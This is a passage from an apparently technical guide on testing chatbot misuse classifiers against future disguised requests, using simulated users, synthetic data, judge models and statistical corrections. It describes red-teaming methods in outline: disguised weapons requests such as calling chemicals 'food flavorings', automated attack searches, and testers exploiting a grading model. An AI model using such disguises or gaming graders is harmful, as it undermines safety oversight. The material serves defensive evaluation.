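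Finally, the developer measures the tested model's errors on these records. To examine a small subgroup instead of a shift, the developer holds X_c at the subgroup's values.

Artificial data can give a better estimate than the real data that produced it, even though the generator adds no new information, because the method relies on the assumption that patterns in the rest of the data also hold in the sparse part. The estimate becomes much less noisy if this assumption is right, but is biased if it is wrong.

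The assumption worked well in the paper's experiments. For subgroups defined by two features at once, such as race and sex, the average error in estimated performance was 11.90 with 3S Testing and 20.29 with the real test set alone. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on American cancer patients and predicted their accuracy on British patients, knowing only how some of the patients' features were distributed in Britain. The average error in predicted accuracy was 0.023 with 3S Testing, compared with 0.258 when they assumed accuracy would be the same as on the American test set and 0.180 when they resampled American patients to match the known British distributions.

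3S Testing can also train several generators from different random starting points and use the spread of their estimates as a measure of uncertainty. The spread reflects the randomness of training, but not mistakes that all the generators share, such as reproducing a relationship in the old data that no longer holds.

For text, X_c could be a message's topic, its language and whether it is disguised, and a language model trained on labelled messages could serve as the generator. Van Breugel and colleagues tested only tabular data, so their error figures don't transfer to text. The method's assumption still applies, and in the running example it means that people who disguise requests in March 2027 will do so in the same ways as people in 2026. This is doubtful because, in the cost model, the users who disguised their requests when enforcement was at 0.3 or below are those who found it easiest.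 Anyone who starts only at 0.9 finds it harder and might copy a ready-made disguise from a website instead of inventing one. The generator could produce thousands of disguised requests without including any that use these ready-made disguises. The paper excludes changes in the relationship between variables from its scope, and it advises particular care when a shift is large or there is little data on the shifted conditions.

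### Prompting a language model to act as a user

A developer can ask a language model for messages that have no counterpart in the records. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, uses two models to generate harmful prompts. The first reads hand-written prompts from a category, groups them by subtype and writes five new examples along with instructions. The second follows the instructions to generate more prompts in batches of 15. Most categories had four batches, or 60 prompts, before deduplication and other filtering.

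Simple prompting often produces repetitive text. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, try to avoid this by giving the language model a persona with two parts. One part describes who the user is, including a short biography, interests and typical comment length. GPT-4o writes it from a real Reddit thread, a type of user (newcomer, regular or longtime) and a few forums drawn at random from a list of 30,472. The other part names a strategy for causing harm and gives its purpose and some examples. The researchers took six strategies from earlier work on trolling and, for a separate experiment, four categories of abusive content. They paired the two parts at random, gave the model the combined persona and a real thread, and had it write a comment.

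They generated 3,000 comments with each of three language models. GPT-4o, which had also written a third of the comments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the comments were harmful. The judges considered about 97% of the comments harmful when the writers had a persona, and about 90% when they had none. Personas also made the text more varied. With Llama 3.1, for example, the vocabulary of the trolling comments grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words. The increase in variety was largest for GPT-4o in the experiment on abusive content. Without a persona, it often refused to write anything harmful, and its entire output contained 152 different words.

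Four moderation classifiers caught on average 31% of the new abusive comments and 13.5% of the new trolling ones. On existing human-written datasets, they caught 63% of the abusive comments from the collection that had supplied the categories, and 24% and 29% of the comments in two trolling collections. Lee and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks have become predictable, possibly because the classifiers saw them in training, and that the new comments are more subtly harmful.

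Another possible explanation is that the simulated comments were milder than real trolling, because companies train models like GPT-4o to avoid open abuse. The paper acknowledges this tendency but counts subtle comments as useful test cases. Some of the comments may also break no rule that the tested classifiers enforce. A remark can provoke people without being hate speech or a threat, and a classifier is then correct to let it through. The 86.5% of trolling comments that got through is therefore not a forecast of any service's miss rate. The random pairing of personas and strategies also doesn't reflect how often real users behave in each way.

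Generated text can also be too easy to detect. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators did well on synthetic benchmarks and much worse on real posts. The paper attributes this to generated hate speech following predictable patterns and lacking the coded or implicit language that people use. The miss rate on generated messages can be higher or lower than the rate on real messages, depending on the generator and its instructions, so no general correction can convert one into the other.

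### Whether generated attacks are new

A simulator of future behaviour should be able to produce harmful messages of kinds that the classifier's developers haven't collected. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, using online comments that people had labelled with five types of toxicity: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit content and attacks on someone's identity. For each test, they held out one type and gave a generator 25 toxic comments that weren't of that type. They then counted how many of the generated comments belonged to the held-out type, how many got past Google's Perspective classifier, and how many did both.

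The methods that were good at evading the classifier mostly produced comments of the types they had started from. Polyjuice, a tool that rewrites sentences with the small language model GPT-2, got 35% to 49% of its comments past the classifier, but only 5% to 14% were of the held-out type. Another method had a large language model first name a kind of toxicity and then rewrite a comment to fit it. This produced more comments of the held-out type (14% to 26%), but fewer evaded the classifier (22% to 32%). In the main comparison, at most 5.4% of any method's comments were of the held-out type and also evaded the classifier.

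These figures may be too generous. A language model classified the comments by type, and its accuracy on a balanced sample was only 76% to 86%, so some apparent discoveries were probably grading errors. The held-out types were also missing only from the 25 starting comments. A large language model has seen many threats and insults in training, but it would not have seen a truly new form of abuse. On the other hand, the main generator was PaLM 2, and current models are far stronger and might follow instructions to change the type of toxicity more reliably.

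Later work found the same tendency in automated attacks on chatbots. *Active Attacks* (2025) examined programs that search for prompts that make a model give harmful replies. The prompts from earlier methods seemed diverse when measured by the distances between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but most fell into a few categories of harm. The paper reports a better spread for its own method, which adapts the target as the search proceeds.

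This is a reason for developers to count kinds of behaviour instead of relying on how far apart the texts are. Lee and colleagues report both measures. Their generated comments covered a wider area of embedding space than any of the eight human-written datasets they compared, but this is the kind of evidence that was misleading for the chatbot attacks. Using personas also improved the spread across types of harm, which is more convincing evidence. But every comment followed one of the strategies the researchers had supplied, and they note that such a list may miss new strategies as they emerge.

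For now, people should probably propose new strategies and language models should write many versions of each. Red-team testers, moderators and forums where users exchange tricks could supply ideas. The miss rate on the resulting messages applies only to those strategies, and the developer should say so when reporting it.

### Training a language model on real user messages

Prompting a chatbot to act as a user has an obvious weakness, in that its developers trained it to write like a helpful assistant. One can instead train a language model on what users wrote. Let u₁, u₂, … be the user's messages in a recorded conversation, a₁, a₂, … the chatbot's replies, and g a short description of what the user wants. Training then minimises

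−Σₜ log p(uₜ | g, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

summed over all the recorded conversations. Ordinary chatbot training applies the same kind of formula to the replies. Here the replies serve only as context, and the model learns which message a user with aim g tends to send next. To generate a test conversation, the developer supplies a new g, has the model write an opening message, passes this to the chatbot and the classifier, and returns their response to the model for the next turn.

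The simulator can produce a user's response to being blocked, which replay leaves out. It can also reproduce spelling mistakes, abrupt requests and other habits that a polite chatbot tends to leave out. The developer can vary the user's aim and the system's responses, while the way users express an aim and react to a response still follows the training data.

The training data therefore needs to contain such reactions. WildChat would provide few examples because most of its conversations are short. A service's own logs may contain many more second attempts, but only from people who faced the old rules. In the running example, these attempts all come from enforcement levels between 0.1 and 0.3. If the developer gives the trained model a conversation in which the service blocks nearly everything, the model will write a fluent next message, but its training data contains no examples of what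 people do in that situation.

Harmful conversations also make up a tiny part of most logs, so a random training sample would contain few of them. Oversampling them in training is a simple remedy, provided the developer sets their frequency separately when building the test set. Otherwise, they would be far too common in the simulated inputs.

### Modelling how many users adopt a behaviour

A language model can write a disguised request, but the scenario also needs the number of users who will send one, which a population model provides. Piet and colleagues' simulator of novice and experienced users was a small example. It used two equations to determine how often each jailbreak appeared and took the text from a website. Replacing the website with a language model would let the simulator also produce new text.

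The cost model in the running example is the start of a population model. If F(z) is the share of harmful requests that come from users whose ratio of effort to benefit, c/b, is below z, then s = F(e). The three measurements don't cover F(z) for z above 0.3, so the developer has to assume a value or a range for F(0.9).

Users also need time to adapt. If some discover disguises on their own and others copy them, one simple description of the change from week t to week t + 1 is

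sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (p + q · sₜ)(S − sₜ).

Here S is the share that would eventually disguise their requests under the new policy, p is the rate of independent discovery, and q now stands for the strength of copying. Research on how new products spread often uses similar equations. Suppose, for illustration, that S = 0.4, p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, and s starts at 0.15. The disguised share then reaches 0.24 after four weeks, 0.31 after eight and 0.36 after twelve. A classifier that looks good in the first month could therefore do noticeably worse in the third, even if no individual disguise becomes more effective.

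To build the test set for a given week, the simulator draws an aim, a topic and a language for each harmful request and marks the request as disguised with probability sₜ. A language model then writes a message to match. Because the simulator sets the share of disguised requests separately from the text, the developer can generate one large pool of plain requests and one of disguised requests, then reweight them for any value of s. The developer can therefore test many assumptions about adoption without generating more text.

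Agent-based models do this in more detail by representing each user separately, including the effort it takes them to disguise requests, their memory of past blocks and perhaps contacts who pass on tricks. The developer can include rules that are awkward to write as a single equation, such as users leaving the service after three blocks in a week. But each rule adds parameters, and an operator with only three measurements of s can't estimate many of them. A simple equation whose assumed values are stated openly is often better.

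Some developers may prefer to let the language model also decide whether a simulated user disguises its next request after being told that the service blocked the last one. The share of disguised requests would then depend on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and the developer could no longer set it directly. In that case, the developer should at least record the resulting share and list it as a fitted component.

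### Matching methods to components

Most simulators will need several of these methods because the components of the scenario change in different ways. The table below lists the methods that suit each component of the invented service. It also includes the chatbot's replies, for classifiers that read them.

| Component | Suitable method | What the method can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of users | Weighted replay, with a population model if blocked users may leave | How many will leave |
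| What users want | Weighted replay for known aims, prompted personas for new ones | How common a new aim will be |
| Topic and language | Weighted replay, or a fitted generator where examples are few | The future share of each topic and language |
| Wording: known disguises | Rule-based edits or a fitted generator | How often users will apply each disguise |
| Wording: new disguises | Strategies proposed by people and written out by a language model | Strategies that nobody has thought of |
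| Reaction to being blocked: how many users change | Population model | The long-run share at an enforcement level of 0.9 |
| Reaction to being blocked: what they write next | Language model trained on user messages | Reactions to enforcement stricter than any on record |
| Chatbot's replies | Deployment Simulation | The user's response to the new reply |
| Prevalence | Weights applied to the finished test set | The future prevalence |
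| Policy that sets the label | New labels under the new rules | How staff will interpret the rules in practice |

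## Labelling the inputs and computing error rates

Before counting the classifier's errors on the generated messages, the developer needs to know which messages violate the policy. These labels can come from the instructions given to the generator, from a judge model (a language model that reads each message and applies the policy), or from a human reviewer. All three sources are sometimes wrong, and a wrong label changes the measured error rates just as a real classifier error would.

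### Labels from the generator's instructions

The easiest method is to label each message according to the instructions used to generate it. If the developer asked for a harmful request, the message is labelled harmful. A well-disguised request still gets the right label, because the developer chose the intent. But the label is wrong whenever the generator doesn't follow its instructions. A language model may refuse, in which case its refusal enters the test set labelled as a harmful request. It may also drift off topic and, for example, write the story that was supposed to contain the request but leave the request out.

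Harmless text of this kind usually passes the classifier and so counts as a miss. Let m be the true miss rate, f the false alarm rate and r the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless. The measured miss rate is then

(1 − r)m + r(1 − f).

In the running example, suppose the classifier misses 40% of disguised requests. If 10% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmless and nearly all of them pass, the measured miss rate is about 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%. The same labelling errors distort a low miss rate much more. If the classifier misses 2% of plain requests, the measured rate would be about 11.8%, almost six times the true rate.

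Harmful messages mislabelled as harmless inflate the measured false alarm rate. Developers often use ordinary traffic as a harmless test set without reviewing it. If 0.1% of that traffic is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those messages, an actual false alarm rate of 0.1% will be measured as 0.19%.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with such errors. The company trained classifiers to block questions and answers about chemical, biological and other weapons, mostly using text that language models had written to match a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution"). The model that generated the text lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, but it still occasionally refused or produced irrelevant text, and the researchers advise filtering out both. Some test prompts were rewritten versions of harmful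 questions. To check that the rewriting had kept the question's meaning, the researchers compared the unrestricted model's answers to both versions and dropped the prompt if the answers had too little in common.

They also removed test prompts that drew no harmful answer from the unrestricted model. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether people can obtain dangerous information. But a service that forbids the request itself should keep those prompts, because a user who disguises a request so heavily that the chatbot can't understand it has still broken the rule. A more capable chatbot might also understand the same request next year.

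### Labels from a judge model

A judge model can identify refusals and stories with no request in them because it reads what the generator wrote. But a disguise that fools the classifier may also fool the judge, which would make the classifier's measured miss rate too low. Suppose the classifier catches 600 of 1,000 disguised harmful requests and misses 400. If the judge recognises 95% of the caught requests but only 60% of the missed ones, it labels 570 of the caught requests and 240 of the missed ones as harmful. The measured miss rate is then 240/810, or about 30%, when the true rate is 40%.

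How well judges agree with people depends heavily on the material, and most of the evidence concerns chatbot replies, not user messages. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio chatbots safer, compared a judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 replies the annotators considered unsafe, but marked 43 of the 314 safe ones as unsafe. In all 43, the chatbot had refused and then added harmless remarks on the same topic. With those error rates, a judge screening traffic in which 1% of items are unsafe would mark about 14.5% of items as unsafe, and fewer than 7 in 100 of those would actually be unsafe.

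Judges seem to do much worse in adversarial tests, where someone is trying to get past a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from such tests and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Developers usually validate judges on fixed test sets, where agreement with people is generally very high, so the results may be a poor guide to how judges handle disguised requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on financial advice, and that language and style also affected their consistency. A developer should therefore measure a judge's accuracy separately for each category, language and type of disguise in the scenario.

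Judges are also vulnerable to anyone who optimises against them. Anthropic paid outside testers up to $15,000 for attacks that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, with a language model grading the answers. Sharma and colleagues report that the most successful testers mostly exploited the grader, some by getting very long answers that earned points through their length. An automated search for messages that the judge labels harmful and the classifier lets through has the same problem, because it will find the judge's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

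### Labels from human reviewers

Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for checking the other two sources, but people are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the chatbot called chemical ingredients "food flavorings". A reviewer who saw only the chatbot's answer would probably consider it harmless, so reviewers need the whole conversation. They shouldn't see the classifier's score or the intended label, since either could influence them. In the *SARSteer* comparison, the annotators likewise couldn't see the judge's label.

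Two reviewers may also disagree because the policy is vague, in which case the message has no single correct label. The developer can then calculate the error rates twice, once counting all disputed messages as harmful and once counting them all as harmless, and report both results.

Reviewers need to check a random sample of the apparently correct results as well as the apparent errors, which are messages labelled harmful that the classifier passed and messages labelled harmless that it flagged. Reviewing only the apparent errors saves time but favours the classifier, because reviewers will correct labels that made it look worse than it is but will never see a harmful message that was labelled harmless and passed.

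### Leakage between training and testing

Even with perfect labels, a test can overstate the classifier's accuracy because of leakage, which occurs when the test inputs contain clues that the classifier could have learned in training but that won't appear in real use. This can happen when the same language model writes the training and test messages from similar instructions, because the classifier has then been trained on the phrases, plots and disguises that the model tends to use. Splitting the messages at random doesn't help because the same model wrote both halves.

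Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reduced this problem by building 5,681 held-out test attacks with rewriting techniques that were absent from the training data. The chatbot and its classifiers together blocked over 95% of them, while the chatbot alone blocked 14%. The classifiers' miss rate is better measured on the attacks that the chatbot would have answered on its own, and about 6% of those got through (5 of every 86). The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the result may be slightly optimistic even for new rewriting techniques.

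Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor system more rigorously. They still trained their classifiers on synthetic data, but tested them on about 7,000 exchanges written by human red-teamers who had contributed no training data. Separating the data by person matters because someone who finds a trick tends to reuse it. Some leakage remained in their experiments with pairs of classifiers, because they used test-set results to choose how much weight to give each score. This probably had little effect on their best pair, for which equal weights were close to the best choice.

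A language model's style and other surface traces of generation can also leak the label if real users wrote all the harmless messages. Sharma and colleagues ran into a related problem when their classifier for chatbot answers did better on supposedly unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. One reason they give is that the rewriting techniques were new only to the classifier for user messages. They also suspect that some of the attacks made the chatbot write strange, poor-quality answers, which were easier to catch. A real attacker would prefer a technique that leaves the answer intact.

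To check for surface traces, the developer can have the same generator write harmless messages in the same styles, such as ordinary stories to accompany requests disguised as fiction. If the classifier flags many of these stories but few real ones of the same kind, it's probably reacting to the generator's style. The developer can also train a very simple model on features such as length and punctuation. If that model can predict the labels, the test set contains surface traces that reveal them.

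Sharma and colleagues also recommend including real traffic in the evaluation, although they say they haven't confirmed all of their advice in controlled experiments. Their own prototype shows why this matters, because it withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of human attacks but would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service. An improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

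Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor on live conversations in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate was probably no higher than that. They also set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, and these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. Even a harmless test set written by real people can therefore overstate the false alarm rate by a factor of more than two. The paper suggests adding training data that better represents production traffic as a future improvement.

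### Error rates under a new mix

With reliable labels, the developer can estimate a miss rate for each group of harmful messages and combine the results for any mix. If group g makes up a share b_g of harmful messages in the scenario and has miss rate m_g, the overall miss rate is

m = Σ b_g · m_g.

Weighting individual messages, as in replay, gives the same result if each message gets the weight b_g/a_g, where a_g is its group's share of the harmful test messages. With either method, the test set must contain every group in the scenario, and each group's miss rate must be the same in the scenario as in the test set.

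In the running example, with miss rates of 2% on plain requests and 40% on disguised ones, this becomes

m(s) = (1 − s) × 2% + s × 40%.

At s = 0.15, the highest share the operator has observed, the overall miss rate is 1.7% + 6% = 7.7%. Disguised requests make up 15% of the harmful messages but account for 78% of the misses.

Operators also want to know how many of the flags are correct, which is the classifier's precision. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, use the standard formula for detectors of AI-generated images. With π for prevalence, it is

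precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

Suppose the service receives one million messages, of which 0.1% violate the policy, and the false alarm rate is 0.1%. The classifier catches about 923 of the 1,000 violations and also flags 999 harmless messages, so its precision is 48%. The same classifier would have a precision of 90% at the 1% prevalence in the component table, and 99.9% in the test set, where half the messages are harmful. The developer should therefore never report precision directly from a test set with an artificial prevalence.

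### Sampling error and zero observed failures

Every rate measured on a limited number of messages has some sampling error. For a miss rate m measured on n independent messages, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

m ± 1.96 · √[m(1 − m)/n].

With 400 disguised requests and a miss rate of 40%, the margin is 4.8 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 1,600 requests. For the overall miss rate, the margin is

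1.96 · √[Σ b_g² · m_g(1 − m_g)/n_g].

With 400 requests of each kind and s = 0.15, this gives an overall miss rate of 7.7% ± 1.4 points. The plain requests contribute more to this margin than the disguised ones because they make up 85% of the mix. The margin doesn't include the uncertainty in s, which the operator measured only to within 0.02. That could shift the miss rate by another 0.8 points.

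Generated messages are often less independent than the formula assumes. Suppose the 400 disguised requests come from 40 strategies with 10 versions each. If one version of a strategy gets through, the others probably will too. With k messages per strategy and a correlation of ρ between their results, the 400 messages carry about as much information as

400 / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For k = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that is only 108, and the margin grows from 4.8 to 9.2 points. Writing more versions of the same 40 strategies would help very little, whereas adding new strategies would help a lot.

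The approximate interval can't be used when there are no errors, because it then has zero width. A classifier with miss rate m has probability (1 − m)ⁿ of catching all n messages. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of m ≈ 3/n. If the classifier catches all 400 messages of some type, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.75%. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no flags, or about 4,700 with one flag.

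Small counts can also make one system look better than another by chance. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on their final system and 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. The final system's rate is 73% lower. But if it were as vulnerable as the previous one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and payment rules also changed between the two tests, and repeated attempts by one person aren't independent. The final system may well be stronger, but these counts alone are weak evidence for it.

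More test messages shrink the sampling error but do nothing about errors in the simulator itself, such as a wrong value of s.

### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Human labels are too expensive to collect for every generated message, and machine labels are too unreliable to use alone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. People label a random sample of n messages, which the judge labels too. The judge alone labels the other N messages. Write Y for the human label and Ŷ for the judge's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated share of harmful messages is

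(average of Ŷ over the N messages) − (average of Ŷ − Y over the n messages).

The second average measures how far the judge is off, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% margin is

1.96 · √[Var(Ŷ − Y)/n + Var(Ŷ)/N].

In the running example, suppose the generator produces 10,000 messages intended as disguised requests, but 1,000 are really harmless. The classifier flags 5,400 and lets 4,600 through. Of those 4,600, only 3,600 (78.3%) are real misses, but the developer doesn't know this. People label a random 400 of the messages that passed, and the judge labels all 4,600. If the judge is right about 95% of harmful and harmless messages alike, it will label about 75.4% of the 4,600 as harmful, and comparison with the human labels will show that this is about 2.8 points too low. The corrected estimate is about 78%, with a margin of 2.5 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin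 of 4 points, and the developer would need about 1,000 to get the same margin without the judge. If a check of the flagged messages confirms that nearly all of them are harmful, the miss rate is 3,600/9,000, or 40%, rather than the 46% found by counting every message that passed as a miss.

The number of human labels the method saves depends on how good the judge is. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' examples, on protein structure, the method needed 316 expert labels to establish a result that would otherwise have taken 799. In another, on health insurance, it needed 5,569 instead of 6,653. A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge recognised only 60% of the missed requests, as in the earlier example, the margin would be 5 points, which is wider than it would be using the human labels alone. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving an unreliable judge less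 weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares PPI++ with other corrections.

The human-labelled sample must be random and separate from any data used to build the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls reusing the same data "double-dipping" and shows with housing prices that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A developer double-dips by adjusting the judge's instructions until its labels match the 400 human labels, then using those same human labels to correct for the judge's errors.

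An older correction, recommended for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), first uses human labels to measure two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful messages that it labels harmful, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless messages that it labels harmless. If the judge calls a share p of the messages harmful, the corrected share is

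(p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This allows the judge to be measured once and the result reused on other messages, which saves labels but can give badly wrong estimates. Suppose Se and Sp are both 95% on plain requests, but Se is only 70% on disguised ones. In a set of disguised requests that are 90% harmful, the judge labels 63.5% as harmful. Correcting this with the figures for plain requests gives 65%, far below the true 90%.

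Fiedler found the same problem when judges graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, where 0 would mean the judge was guessing. Reusing the judge's measured accuracy across models led to the confident conclusion, for biology, that the better model was worse. The judge in the simulator therefore needs a separate human-labelled sample for each kind of disguise.

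None of these corrections can fix a wrong simulated population. Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled messages to come from the same population as the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some cases where the populations differ. In one example, they count plankton in images from 2014 using human labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the images. This works because plankton looked the same in both years. For the chatbot service, labelling many simulated messages can give a very precise miss rate for those messages, but no one can label a sample of what real users will send in March 2027.

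## Checking the simulator against behaviour already observed

The developer can compare simulated users with real users already on record, though not yet with the real users of March 2027. The simplest check is whether simulated users behave like real ones. A more useful check is whether the classifier makes the same errors on both. The most demanding check is a backtest, in which the developer builds the simulator from data up to a past date and tests whether it predicts what happened next.

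### Resemblance to real users

Level fidelity is the agreement between simulated and real behaviour under the same, already observed conditions. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured it for 24 simulators. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave each simulator a summary of what the real user had wanted. The simulator then held its own conversation with a chatbot. A language model described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, including how the user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters. If P and Q are the distributions of real and simulated conversations over the clusters, the gap between them is the Jensen–Shannon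 divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

The divergence between two sets of real users with similar aims was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users. On writing, the lowest divergence was 0.411, for UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. The next lowest was 0.466. A linear classifier distinguished real from simulated embeddings with 90.9% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the simulator, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 1.64 to 1.99, out of a maximum of 2.

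On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some useful behaviour, such as rejecting a proposed solution and asking for another. But it rarely produced the terse messages and curt orders of real users, and it added far too many greetings and thanks.

Mehri and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing. These gains are small compared with the divergence that remains, and they depend on the two simulators having different faults. A pair that behaved alike did worse than the better simulator alone.

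Some of the measured gap may reflect reactions to different chatbots, since the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5. When the researchers embedded the conversations themselves instead of the behaviour descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. They dismiss this result as an effect of shared topics and vocabulary. But a misuse classifier takes the conversation itself as input, so its errors may depend on topics and vocabulary as much as on behaviour.

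### Simulated users who cooperate too much

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers with the same chatbot. The 165 airline and retail tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. An index from 0 to 100 compared the simulators with people on four measures of behaviour, the chatbot's success rate and the ratings users gave it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

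The simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while people waited until the agent asked.

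An assistant's low success rate with simulated users doesn't prove that those users are realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which more realistic simulated users made assistants look worse, and presents this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative users hide. In the τ-bench study, however, the agent also did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues attributed this to the models' difficulty in following their role instructions.

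People paid to play customers can't really lose interest in the purchase, so Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen cut off 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and had a simulator write the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

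Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Messages that showed the customer considering a purchase made up 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulator produced a question about the price. On the five-step scale, the simulator overstated the interest of non-buyers by an average of 0.40 and that of buyers by only 0.09. Among buyers, the share of messages that showed the customer considering a purchase was still too high, at 46.6% in the simulation compared with 33.7% in the real conversations.

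Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. Its error fell to +0.10 for non-buyers but became −0.19 for buyers, and Chen concludes that the instruction had merely moved the error. But even a perfect simulator could show much the same pattern if it saw only the conversation so far. Customers who have privately decided against buying will often sound less interested than that conversation suggests, and those about to pay will often sound more interested. Because the simulator isn't given the customer's decision, it will overstate the interest of non-buyers and understate that of buyers even if it gets the overall mix right. Weighted by the numbers of buyers and non-buyers in the full dataset, the average error fell from +0.31 to about +0.02 with the instruction. The original simulator therefore showed too much interest overall, and the instruction may have worked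 better than Chen suggests. In a misuse test, the developer can avoid the problem by using the population model to set the share of users who give up, and telling each simulated user whether it is one of them.

Newer simulators can also push back too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user claimed. Four of the five simulators disputed the chatbot's answer or insisted on their own position more often than real users did, by 13 to 26 percentage points. The fifth, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 5 points less often. The excess among the other four may be overstated, because the language model that labelled the replies missed some terse real ones in which users just repeated a request. Still, a developer should check that a simulator is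 too agreeable before correcting for it.

The usual scores for simulators can miss such faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, stopping too early or approving broken work. They then checked whether three existing sets of measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Each set detected only five or six of the ten faults, and users who approved broken work even got better combined scores. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures. Developers can use the same method by planting a fault that matters for their own test, such as users who never try again after a block, and seeing whether their checks detect it.

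### The effect on a misuse test

None of these studies measured misuse, so the effect on a misuse test is an inference. An over-cooperative simulated user would probably state a harmful aim openly in the first message, much as simulated customers volunteer their order number, which would make the request easier to catch. After a block, it would probably apologise and stop more often than a real user. Both faults would make the classifier look better than it is.

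In the running example, suppose that everybody starts with a plain request, which the classifier misses 2% of the time. Of those it blocks, 30% try once more with a disguised request, which it misses 40% of the time. The share of users who get through is then

2% + 98% × 30% × 40% ≈ 13.8%.

If only 10% of the blocked simulated users try again, the test gives 5.9%, less than half the true figure, even though every simulated message is realistic.

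The false alarm rate could also be too low, because polite simulated users would seldom send the angry but harmless messages that a classifier might wrongly flag. A simulator whose users push back too often could cause the opposite errors by producing too many second attempts and angry messages.

### Agreement on the classifier's errors

The developer can compare error rates directly by running the classifier on real and simulated messages from the same period. This can give a different result from checking how closely the simulated messages resemble real ones, because the classifier responds to only some features of a message. For example, if simulated users are polite three times as often as real ones but politeness barely affects the score, the miss rate will hardly change.

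A simulator can also look almost perfect and predict the wrong miss rate. Let TV be the total variation distance between real and simulated harmful messages, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of messages. The messages that the classifier misses are one such set, so

|m_sim − m_real| ≤ TV,

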